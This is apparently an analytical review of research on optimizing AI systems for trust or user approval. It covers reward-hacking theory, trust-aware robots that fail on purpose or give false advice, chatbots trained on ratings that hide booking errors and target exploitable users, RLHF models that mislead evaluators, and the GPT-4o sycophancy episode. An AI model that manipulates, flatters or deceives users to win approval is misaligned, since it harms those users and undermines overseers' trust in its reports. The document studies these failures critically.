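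*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that an earlier definition is stricter. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the goal. They prove that if an agent can choose any policy, including policies that act partly at random, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy as the goal does and those that give every policy the same score, which are useless.

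"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" illustrates the problem with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. All three rooms matter equally, but the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, raising the proxy never lowers the goal. But it can if the robot cleans a room only some of the time. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the goal. Replacing it with a robot that cleans only the attic, which scores 1 on both, would raise the proxy and lower the goal.

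Skalse and colleagues also show that other unhackable proxies exist when the agent has a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this result, which fails if, for example, there are only two policies and one is better than the other.

Measured trust is therefore almost certainly hackable in the strict sense, but so is nearly every other practical measure, including test accuracy. The theorem gives no reason to think trust is a worse target than the alternatives. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking, because training may never find the harmful policies.

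In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested randomly generated proxies for a true reward in small simulated worlds. As they optimized the proxies harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the proxies, so it is weak evidence of how often optimizing for user trust would cause the same problem.

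Their explanation is geometric. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and training moves the policy through this solid in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the solid, this also improves the goal if the proxy's direction and the goal's are less than 90 degrees apart. Once the policy reaches a face, it can only move along that face, which may make the goal worse. Similarly, a team with time to spare can improve both reliability and presentation, but once all its time is taken, doing more of one means doing less of the other.

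Karwowski and colleagues prove that a developer who knows an upper limit on this angle can stop before the goal declines. The developer stops once the gain on the proxy is too small relative to the size of the change in behavior. This rule prevented every decline in their experiments, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee does not hold if the assumed limit is too low. Estimating the angle for trust would require an independent way to judge how much trust a system deserves.

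### When the measure is a person's state of mind

Measured trust comes from the people who use the system, and the system can change what they know, what they expect and how carefully they check its work. It can therefore interfere with the measurement itself, whereas blocking an on-ramp doesn't affect anyone's speedometer.

Some simpler machines also affect their own evaluation. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that fooled the model scoring it by placing itself between a camera and the object it was meant to grasp. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' environments, a robot can earn extra reward by standing in a sprinkler, because from there all the tomatoes it should be watering look watered. A designer can try to keep a robot away from its sensors, but an assistant cannot avoid influencing its users, because even accurate information changes their minds. Its designer would have to separate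 good influence from bad, which is much harder than forbidding all influence.

Suppose a system gets 10% of its answers wrong and users catch half of these errors, so they see errors in 5% of answers. Halving the number of errors would reduce this to 2.5%. So would halving the share of errors users catch, perhaps by making the answers sound more confident. If trust depends on the errors people see, it would rise equally in both cases. But the errors users miss would fall from 5% of answers to 2.5% in the first case and rise to 7.5% in the second.

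When users become less watchful, the incentive to improve reliability later also weakens. Removing one percentage point of errors used to reduce visible errors by half a point, and now reduces them by a quarter point. In the effort model, this is like halving a. If a and b were equal before, the best share of effort to spend on reliability drops from 0.5 to 0.2, even though persuasion has become no more effective. This feedback is a better reason to single out trust than the general theorems.

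Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will go from exploiting gaps in an evaluation to weakening the evaluation, by producing work that is harder to assess. They give only a partial argument for this. When users are the evaluators, a less capable system may also manage this, since a confident tone could be enough to stop some people from checking.

A system's influence on user trust can also make trust a better measure of reliability. If users trust a system more after verifying its answers, a very reliable system could gain trust by making its answers easier to check. Honesty could also gain a system more trust over time if it deals repeatedly with the same users, who may discover errors later.

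### Are proxies themselves the problem?

Schools often benefit from using test scores, and doctors from using blood pressure. One could therefore object that proxies are fine in themselves and the trouble comes from optimizing them too hard. The philosopher Neth argues against maximizing proxies in *Against Proxy Optimization*, but much of the analysis supports this objection.

Neth starts from a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about a world with several valuable features that compete for limited resources. If a proxy counts only some of the features, maximizing it pushes all the others down to their lowest possible levels. Neth points out that this doesn't always make things worse. In one example, the true value is the sum of two features, x and y, and the proxy is x alone. Maximizing the proxy raises x to about 4.25 and reduces y to 0. The total falls from 6 to about 4.25 if both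 features start at 3, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if both start at 2.

For a chatbot, x could be the qualities users can judge, such as clarity, and y could be accuracy on matters they cannot check. Maximizing trust might then improve a poor chatbot but damage a good one. Neth's condition for harm is that reducing some neglected feature to its minimum would leave things worse than they are now, whatever happens to the other features. This is plausible for a reasonably accurate medical chatbot, since no amount of clarity makes up for dangerous advice, but less plausible for an app that recommends music.

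Neth concludes that proxies may be acceptable "if you don't optimize too hard", and suggests stopping when things start to get worse. This fits the results on penalties and early stopping, and it means the Goodhart argument is compatible with measuring trust and making modest use of it. But optimizing gently is not always enough. If a team starts with all its effort in reliability, even the first shift toward persuasion reduces reliability. And if a company keeps releasing whichever version scores best, the optimization accumulates even if each step is small.

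Stopping in time also requires someone to notice that the system is getting worse. Neth acknowledges that this is difficult when the goal is hard to measure or the effects are delayed. Trust adds another difficulty, because the system has been influencing the users a developer would naturally ask. Those users may be most satisfied just when the developer ought to stop. The developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on users' opinions, such as an audit of accepted answers, but companies often measure trust in the first place because such evidence is expensive.

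## What do robots do when they are programmed to seek trust?

The effects of pursuing trust are easier to see in robots than in commercial chatbots, because robot designers write down exactly what their machines should maximize. Most of the relevant research concerns trust-aware robots, which estimate how much a person trusts them and plan accordingly. Their goal is usually to do a task well, and trust matters because people keep stopping a robot they distrust. In a few studies, trust is part or all of the goal.

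### How a trust-aware robot plans

A robot cannot observe trust, so it infers it from what people do. The usual method is a partially observable Markov decision process, a way of choosing a series of actions when something important is hidden. The robot estimates how likely each level of trust is. The estimate shifts toward low trust when the person stops the robot and toward high trust when the person lets it work. The robot also updates the estimate after each success or failure, using a model of how trust responds to performance. It then predicts whether the person will intervene in each possible next action and picks the plan with the highest expected total reward, accounting for how its current actions will affect later trust.

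Chen and colleagues built a trust-seeking planner for a robot arm that clears a table of three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. If a person stops the robot from picking up an object, the person picks it up instead.

| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the model, a person who believes the robot will succeed with probability b lets it take the glass with probability

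1 / (1 + e^−(3b − 9(1 − b))).

This is about 14% if b is 0.6 and 86% if b is 0.9. Higher trust raises b, so building trust can greatly affect whether the robot gets to move the glass.

Chen and colleagues fitted the model to the choices and trust ratings of 222 people online. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell further when it had been high. The model predicted people's choices only slightly better than a version that left trust out, which is unsurprising because reported trust and reliance are usually only weakly related.

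### Building trust and lowering it

In the experiments with people, the robot never failed. A robot that ignored trust went for the glass first because it was worth the most, and many people stopped it. The trust-aware robot started with the bottles, which carried no penalty for failure, and left the glass until last. Teams with this robot scored significantly higher, among 201 people who watched videos online and among 20 who worked with a real robot in the laboratory. In the laboratory, people working with the trust-aware robot intervened on the glass 71% less often than people working with the other robot, and they never intervened on the can.

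Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots, even though the trust-aware one did better. Its advantage came mainly from reaching for the glass after people had already seen it succeed several times. These experiments are good evidence that a robot can benefit from taking trust into account. But they provide little evidence about the dangers of maximizing trust, because people can hardly trust a robot too much if it never fails.

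Chen and colleagues studied failures only in simulation, using their fitted model in place of people. The simulated robot failed with the glass 90% of the time, so letting it try scored an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points, compared with 0 if the person intervened. They also let the robot fail on purpose with any object.

The robot that maximized the team's score reached for the can first, which helped it gauge the person's trust. If the person intervened, the robot inferred that trust was already low and did not fail on purpose. If the person let it take the can, it inferred that trust was high and deliberately failed with the bottles. By the time it reached for the glass, the person had become likely to intervene.

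These failures lost the robot little reward, because Chen and colleagues had cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3. Failing with all three bottles lost it at most 0.9 points, which was worthwhile if it made the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to save the glass (0.9/7.8). At the original reward, the increase would have had to be about 38 percentage points. Whether the robot fails on purpose therefore depends on the rewards chosen. That is separate from whether deliberate failure is an acceptable way to correct excessive trust.

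Another simulated robot maximized trust instead and reached for the glass first. Trust was lowest at the start, so the person was most likely to intervene then, and intervening would keep them from seeing the robot fail. If the person didn't intervene, an early failure would reduce trust less than a later one. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this robot averaged −1.65 points, while the one that maximized the team's score averaged −1.36.

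The trust-maximizing robot behaved partly as the Goodhart argument predicts, since it timed its actions so that people would be less likely to see it fail. But an intervention also saved the glass, so it prevented the failure as well as hiding it. When Chen and colleagues simulated a score-maximizing robot that could not fail on purpose, it also started with the glass. The difference in scores may therefore come largely from the deliberate failures, which don't help a robot maximize trust.

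### When a reward for trust makes a robot more honest

Sometimes the damage comes from leaving trust out of the objective. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear, which takes time. The person then goes in and finds out whether there was a threat. Their trust rises when the advice matches what they find and falls by a larger amount when it doesn't.

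The simulated person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust. Guo and colleagues compared two assumptions about what the person does otherwise. In the "disuse" model, the person ignores the robot and relies on less accurate information from before the mission. In the "reverse psychology" model, the person does the opposite of what the robot advises.

Suppose trust is 0.33 and the robot detects a likely threat. If it recommends the gear, a reverse-psychology person puts it on a third of the time. If it recommends going without, they put it on two-thirds of the time. The false advice also lowers trust to about 0.29, which makes the person more likely to do the opposite at the next site. A robot rewarded only for the mission therefore gave false advice when trust was below about one half, which lowered trust further.

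To correct this, Guo and colleagues added a bonus for advice that raised trust. The bonus started at about 30 points and shrank almost to nothing by the last site. For comparison, wearing the gear when there is no threat scores 44 points worse than going without it, and going without it when there is a threat scores 49 points worse than wearing it. With the bonus, the robot gave honest advice at most levels of trust, but it still manipulated distrustful people at the last site. The table gives average results for a robot with accurate sensors that correctly expects reverse psychology.

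| Initial trust | Mission reward without bonus | Mission reward with bonus | Final trust without bonus | Final trust with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | −798 | −801 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.33 | −768 | −833 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The bonus barely lowered the robot's score when trust started high. When trust started low, the bonus lowered the score by 65 points, or about 8%, because the robot stopped manipulating people in a way that had worked. But this manipulation fails if the robot's model of people is wrong. When the model predicted that distrustful people would do the opposite of what the robot recommended, but they in fact used their own judgment, the robot scored −809 without the bonus and −763 with it. With a model that correctly predicted people would use their own judgment, the robot did not manipulate them even without the bonus.

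Guo and colleagues cite research showing that people sometimes use reverse psychology on each other, but they did not test whether anyone responds to a robot this way. It seems unlikely that many people would take off protective gear just because a robot they distrust told them to wear it.

The simulation is a counterexample to the idea that rewarding trust always makes a system less honest, because the robot could gain trust only by giving advice that turned out to be right. The person checked every recommendation by walking into the site, and the robot had no way to flatter them or hide a mistake. The design therefore made Premise 1, that measured trust can rise without a rise in warranted trust, nearly false. The same is not true of a chatbot whose users rarely check its answers.

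### Why a small bonus differs from maximizing trust

Trust would be a poor sole objective even in this simulation. With Guo and colleagues' penalties, the gear is worth wearing if the chance of a threat is above about 47%. Advice to wear it is more likely to be right than wrong if the chance is above 50%, so the best advice for the mission is nearly always the best advice for gaining trust. If the penalty for an injury were 1,000 points instead of 100, the gear would be worth wearing whenever the chance of a threat was above about 4%. But at a 10% chance, advice to wear it would look wrong nine times out of ten, so a robot programmed only to gain trust would advise against it.

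In *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) proved that a designer can limit a robot's bonus for gaining trust so as to cap how much task performance it will give up for trust. The robot receives a bonus when trust rises and loses the same amount when trust falls back, so it can't gain by repeatedly losing and regaining trust. Ignoring the discounting of future rewards, the total bonus depends only on where trust starts and ends.

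Let V be the task reward and B the total bonus under the policy that is best for the task alone, and let V′ and B′ be the same quantities under the policy the robot actually chooses. Since the robot maximizes the sum,

V′ + B′ ≥ V + B, and therefore V − V′ ≤ B′ − B.

If the total bonus can never vary by more than 30 points, the robot will never give up more than 30 points of task reward to get it. A robot that maximizes only trust doesn't count task reward at all, so there is no limit to how much of it the robot will give up.

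The cap also limits what the bonus can achieve. In simulations of the same search mission, the robot was honest at more levels of trust with a cap of 30 points than with no bonus, and at most levels with a cap of 300. A designer who wants a stronger effect must therefore accept a larger possible loss. The guarantee covers only what the task reward measures. If that reward ignores whether users understand the risks they are taking, the robot could leave them badly misinformed without breaching the cap.

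### Exploiting trust that people already have

A robot can take advantage of a person's trust even if it isn't rewarded for being trusted. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) analyzed a game in which a person and a robot set a table over two rounds. Each can carry up to two plates in a round, but they can't both carry plates in the same round. Both gain a point for every plate on the table at the end. For carrying n plates in a round, the robot loses 0.2n² points and the person loses 0.25n² points, but the person doesn't know the robot's penalty.

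If the person knew how hard carrying plates was for the robot, the robot would carry two in each round. It would score 4 − 1.6 = 2.4, and the person would score 4. But the robot scores higher if it carries one plate and stops. A trusting person, meaning someone who assumes the robot isn't trying to influence them, concludes that carrying plates must be hard for it and brings two in the second round. The robot then scores 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, the person scores 3 − 1 = 2, and the table has three plates instead of four.

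Suspicion helps only if the person has other information. Someone who realizes the robot may be pretending, but has no idea how hard carrying is for it, still brings two plates. If a suspicious person has good reason to think carrying is easy for the robot, seeing it bring one plate doesn't convince them otherwise, and the robot's best choice is to carry all four. A trusting person with the same information still brings two plates.

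A robot can also benefit people by misleading them. In another of Losey and Sadigh's simulations, a person and a robot pushed a table toward a goal, and the robot first pulled it the wrong way so that the person would take over. Both had a lower total cost than when the robot pushed toward the goal throughout.

Losey and Sadigh also tried a simple version of the strategy on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to keep a simulated pole balanced on a cart. A virtual robot either helped throughout or started by pushing the pole off balance to get them more involved. The pushing did get them more involved, but the pole stayed upright for less of the time. People who worked with the misleading robot tended to think, wrongly, that its goal was not to keep the pole upright. Yet they were about as confident that they understood its goal as they were with the helpful robot.

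This study is small, and a fixed rule controlled the robot. But it supports premise 4, that users' corrections may come too late or be too weak, because people who don't realize a robot has misled them have no reason to correct it. Losey and Sadigh had a benign use in mind, keeping rehabilitation robots from doing so much that patients stop trying.

### Trust-seeking robots in tests with people

The idea of trust-seeking robots is at least a decade old. *Towards Efficient Collaborations with Trust-Seeking Adaptive Robots*, by Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek, describes robots that would reduce manual interventions and "actively seek for greater trust". In *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, Xu (2016) developed a program that estimated a supervisor's trust from moment to moment. When trust fell, the robot switched to more conservative control to win it back. Xu reports that this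 made teams more efficient in experiments with users and in field trials.

In *Case-Based Behavior Adaptation Using an Inverse Trust Metric*, Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha had a simulated robot estimate how trustworthy it was and adapt its behavior accordingly. Their approach treats interruptions and failures as signs of poor performance, although an operator may interrupt a robot because something more urgent came up. A robot that tries to be interrupted less is in effect optimizing its override rate, which also falls when supervisors stop paying attention. A robot that can change only how it moves probably has few ways to make supervisors less attentive, but one that writes its own status reports would have more.

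More recent robots have gained trust by admitting their limits. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studied a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves while a person supervised. The team scored 3 points when the robot succeeded on its own, 1 when the robot asked for help, and 0 when the person interrupted, and it lost 4 when the robot failed. With hard objects the robot succeeded 75% of the time, so an uninterrupted attempt was worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average.

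According to a model fitted to data from 33 earlier participants, supervisors with high trust let the robot try a hard object 94% of the time, and those with low trust 43% of the time. An attempt was therefore worth about 1.18 points when trust was high and 0.54 when it was low, compared with 1 for asking for help. The trust-aware robot asked for help with hard objects unless it was at least 73% sure that trust was high. A second robot, which ignored trust, valued every attempt at the average of 1.02 points, so it never asked for help.

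Eighteen people each worked with both robots. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other, and people also reported trusting the trust-aware robot more. Its goal was the team's score, so the extra trust was a by-product. It is less clear that the robot needed to estimate trust. The other robot chose never to ask for help because of a difference of 0.02 points, so a robot that always asked for help with hard objects would have had almost the same expected score. Such a robot might also have gained trust by asking, but Mangalindan and colleagues did not test one.

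A planner also needs an accurate model of its users. Mangalindan and colleagues estimated an 82% chance that a person starts out with high trust. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fitted a similar model to data from 16 online participants and estimated a 94% chance that a person starts out with low trust, perhaps because these participants had seen the robot fail during practice. A robot that relied on the wrong estimate might fail on purpose in front of someone who already distrusted it.

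Some researchers want self-driving cars to use their movements to influence other drivers. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025) proposes a method for this, but tests it only in simulation and assumes that a driver's trust never changes. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues tested a related idea on 30 people in a driving simulator. Three versions of a self-driving car each tried to merge into each person's lane 20 times. The "trust" version behaved predictably and signaled that it would give way. The "influence" version kept drivers unsure what it would do so that they would hold back, and the third switched between these strategies. All three had the same safety limits.

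Drivers trusted the predictable car most, giving it a median rating of 5 out of 7, compared with 3 for the car that switched and 2 for the unpredictable one. They also learned to exploit it, and yielded to it less as the encounters went on. The car that switched was about as good at getting drivers to yield as the unpredictable one, but drivers found both uncomfortable.

This is probably the closest that these studies come to testing a trust-maximizing robot on people, and the robot did its own task worse. But the drivers' trust was earned, because they had good reason to trust a car that gave way to them. The car's passengers would be worse off, since they would wait longer to change lanes. The car followed a formula for predictable, accommodating driving that Mun and colleagues had chosen to represent trust. It did not search for whatever would raise drivers' ratings, so it had no opportunity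 to discover a less honest way of gaining their trust.

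## What do language models learn from user approval?

Unlike the self-driving car in the simulator, a language model trained on user approval can discover its own ways to earn that approval. But approval is a less accurate measure of trust than a questionnaire, because people can like an answer without believing it, or enjoy a chatbot's flattery but trust the chatbot less because of it. So even if training on approval makes a model less honest, training on trust scores might not do equal damage.

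Approval is still useful evidence about premises 2 and 3, that optimization can find ways to raise the measure without making the system more trustworthy, and that these ways are easier than making it more reliable. Inferring trust from approval is safest when users approve of an answer because they believe it. For example, someone who gives a thumbs-up to a false confirmation of a restaurant booking will probably go to the restaurant expecting a table.

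### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta, and used other language models to play the users.

1. The chatbot holds a batch of conversations, in each of which it replies once or twice.
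2. Another model, with instructions to take the user's point of view, rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely. The new version of the chatbot then starts the next round.

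They did this in four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user describes a temptation, such as drugs or theft | To encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see | To hide the error |
| Advice | A user is unsure about doing something risky, such as gambling | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | A user asks a question that reveals their views | To agree strongly, however extreme the views |

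Before training, the chatbot behaved well in almost every conversation, although it gave some bad advice and already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. In follow-up experiments on the therapy setting, the chatbot eventually gave harmful replies 100% of the time when users who rewarded such replies raised the most dangerous topics.

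In the booking setting, simulated users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned not to mention it. Sometimes it told them the booking had gone through, and at other times it asked for more details as if nothing had happened or suggested that the trip might not be a good idea. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll points out that this deception doesn't depend on finding gullible users, because no user can see the error. The user would discover the truth eventually, but only after giving the rating.

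### Exploiting a small minority

Not everyone in the therapy setting would realistically reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users into two groups. Exploitable users gave high ratings when the chatbot endorsed what they wanted to do, and the others did so when it gave sound advice. The chatbot could read notes on each user, which described the exploitable ones as gullible or dependent on its advice and the others as independent.

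Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful replies while treating the rest normally. One test used two nearly identical descriptions of a restaurant owner who had shouted at a cook and snapped at his wife. In one, he was willing to explore the causes of his anger, and the chatbot praised him for admitting the harm and offered to help. In the other, he believed the chatbot's advice was infallible, and it told him to assert his dominance and said that his wife should be more submissive.

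A simple model explains why a small minority is enough. Let f be the share of exploitable users. Suppose a harmful reply raises the rating by g when the user is exploitable and lowers it by l when the user is not. A chatbot that treats everyone alike gains from harmful replies only if

fg > (1 − f)l.

With f at 2%, g would have to be more than 49 times l. But a chatbot that can tell the groups apart never incurs the loss l, so it gains however small f is. *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, a summary of the same research, reports that harm to exploitable users hardly depended on their share of all users, and suggests that it depends instead on the absolute number of examples the model can learn from. If 2% of a chatbot's 100 million users were exploitable, that would be 2 million people.

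The chatbot learned to target exploitable users even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In a variation where half the users were exploitable, the only difference in the notes was that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the red group faster than when the notes described people as gullible. When the two groups had no notes and sent identical opening messages, the chatbot had to tell them apart by their later replies and often made mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

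To target people in this way, the chatbot needed only a clue that correlated with high ratings. The trained models' written reasoning also contained few plans to deceive and mostly presented harmful advice as good for the user. *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs* describes a case in which a model was told in its prompt that thousands of doctors were certain a user would die from taking methamphetamine. The model concluded that the doctors were wrong.

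### Two attempted fixes

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This reduced the harmful behavior only slightly, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the therapy chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved. The tests also missed the chatbot that targeted 2% of users, which scored about the same as before training.

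The second fix used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting it changed the form of the deception. In one conversation, a user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival and wondered whether reading subtitles would be tiring. When the booking tool returned an error, the original chatbot mentioned a technical problem, while the one trained on ratings invented a price of $50 and offered to book. The chatbot trained with the filter didn't mention the error, agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first.

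The filter seems to have failed in two ways. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful. The chatbot may have learned that slightly more indulgent replies earned slightly higher ratings, and become even more indulgent as a result. In the booking and advice settings, the filter missed many of the subtler manipulations, even though its instructions for the booking setting included the fact that users could not see the errors.

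Carroll compares fixing manipulative behavior to a game of "whack a mole", because the reward for manipulation remains after each fix. A more capable filter would probably catch more manipulation. But a remark about subtitles can be either fair advice or a diversion, and telling which may require knowing why the model made it.

### Limits of simulated feedback

These experiments are much better evidence for premise 2 than for the rest of the argument. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some users reward harmful replies, so the results don't show how many real people would do so. The experiments show that if some users do, a simple training method can produce a model that finds and exploits them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the setup are unrealistic, and say they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge, not how often it does. They give cost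 and ethics as reasons for not training on real users.

The booking setting hardly tests premise 3. The tool always failed, so the chatbot could not earn approval by booking successfully, and the return on reliability (*a* in premise 3) was zero by design. If the tool usually worked, the easiest way to please users might be to use it properly and retry after an error. The setting also assumes premise 4, because the conversation ended before users could find out that they had no ticket.

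### Misleading human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides a better test of premise 3, using real people and tasks with known answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training a reward model to predict people's judgments and then training a language model to score well on it. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators whether answers were correct, which is closer to measuring trust than asking whether they liked the answers.

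In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with two rewards. One came from a "general" reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. The other came from a "task-specific" reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. In the other task, a model of about the same size wrote short programs. There was too little human feedback to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They had found that evaluators also tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

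The evaluators were 35 freelancers for the reading task and 10 students with programming experience for the coding task. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. Training increased the share of answers they approved by 9.4 percentage points on the reading task with the general reward, 6.0 on the reading task with the task-specific reward, and 14.3 on the coding task. The share of answers that were correct barely changed.

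| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | Mistaken judgments, before | Mistaken judgments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. Reduced effort does not explain this, because they used the full three minutes in the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so the result was not due to a few unusually gullible people.

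The trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with more convincing invented evidence, such as statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tend to write. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator thought of but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

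Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This shows that the models could have improved, but when the reward reflected what people believed, training made them more persuasive instead, as premise 3 predicts. People's judgments had some value before this training. In programming, their correlation with correctness was 0.49, compared with 0.59 for the two-test reward.

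The evaluators had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read. Their high error rates before training suggest that many were close to guessing. With more time, they might have caught more errors. They also never had to live with the consequences of a wrong answer, whereas a programmer whose code fails at work will find out. The study therefore provides little evidence about premise 4. But many people who rate chatbots also spend little time checking, and developers who inspect a few answers by hand could be misled in the same way.

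### The GPT-4o update

Both experiments used small models that are now outdated. In April 2025 the problem appeared in ChatGPT, with real users and a much larger model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, led it to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on a combination of rewards that reflect, among other things, whether answers are correct, safe, and liked by users. This update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes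 prefer agreeable answers.

Before the release, automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior generally looked good. So did A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given a new version with those of other users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model seemed slightly off, but the company's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

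*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company chose a new version of ChatGPT. Engineers created many candidates and gave users the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and people who had it were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, but the company released it anyway.

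The episode fits Premise 2 of the argument in two ways. Training used approval as a reward, and managers then used approval and daily returns to choose which version to release. Even if the new training reward had had no effect, the A/B tests would still have favored a sycophantic candidate over the alternatives.

The GPT-4o episode doesn't show which change caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison that removes them one at a time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams investigating HH, the April version, blamed the heavy weight that training had given to conversations users liked. This makes the ratings a more likely cause, but the employees reached that conclusion after the event. The previous version, GG, released in late March, was sycophantic too, so the reward added in April cannot be the whole explanation. Earlier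 versions may also have learned from user ratings, since *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement about the episode, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how the company teaches its models to behave.

### How quickly did users correct it?

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Users immediately complained and mocked it online. One asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and got the reply that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

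This counts against premise 4, which says that users' corrections come too late or too weakly to remove the advantage. The correction took only a few days, and the public reaction prompted it when the company's own tests had not. However, the flattery was absurd enough to become a joke. The errors in Wen and colleagues' experiments would be much harder to notice, and nobody would complain about a false booking confirmation until they tried to use it.

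The correction was also incomplete. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, an earlier version that was itself sycophantic, because the company did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI released GPT-5, a less validating default model, in August.

They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how much of the harm sycophancy caused, since some of these people might have had a crisis anyway. Some people in trouble kept returning to ChatGPT and spent many hours a day on it, which a company tracking return visits would have counted as success. The users who complained about HH were not necessarily the ones it put most at risk.

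Acting on user complaints can also make a model worse. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users complained that it was cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. Stanford psychiatrists working with Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, had compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. If OpenAI had simply acted on the complaints, it might have undone some of that improvement.

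### How developers use user feedback now

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy before release, give more weight to expert testers, and block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability even when A/B tests look good. It did not promise to stop training on user ratings, which it said are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Under these measures, a high approval score would not be enough to justify a release, but training would still reward agreeableness, so their success depends on whether the tests detect subtler forms of sycophancy.

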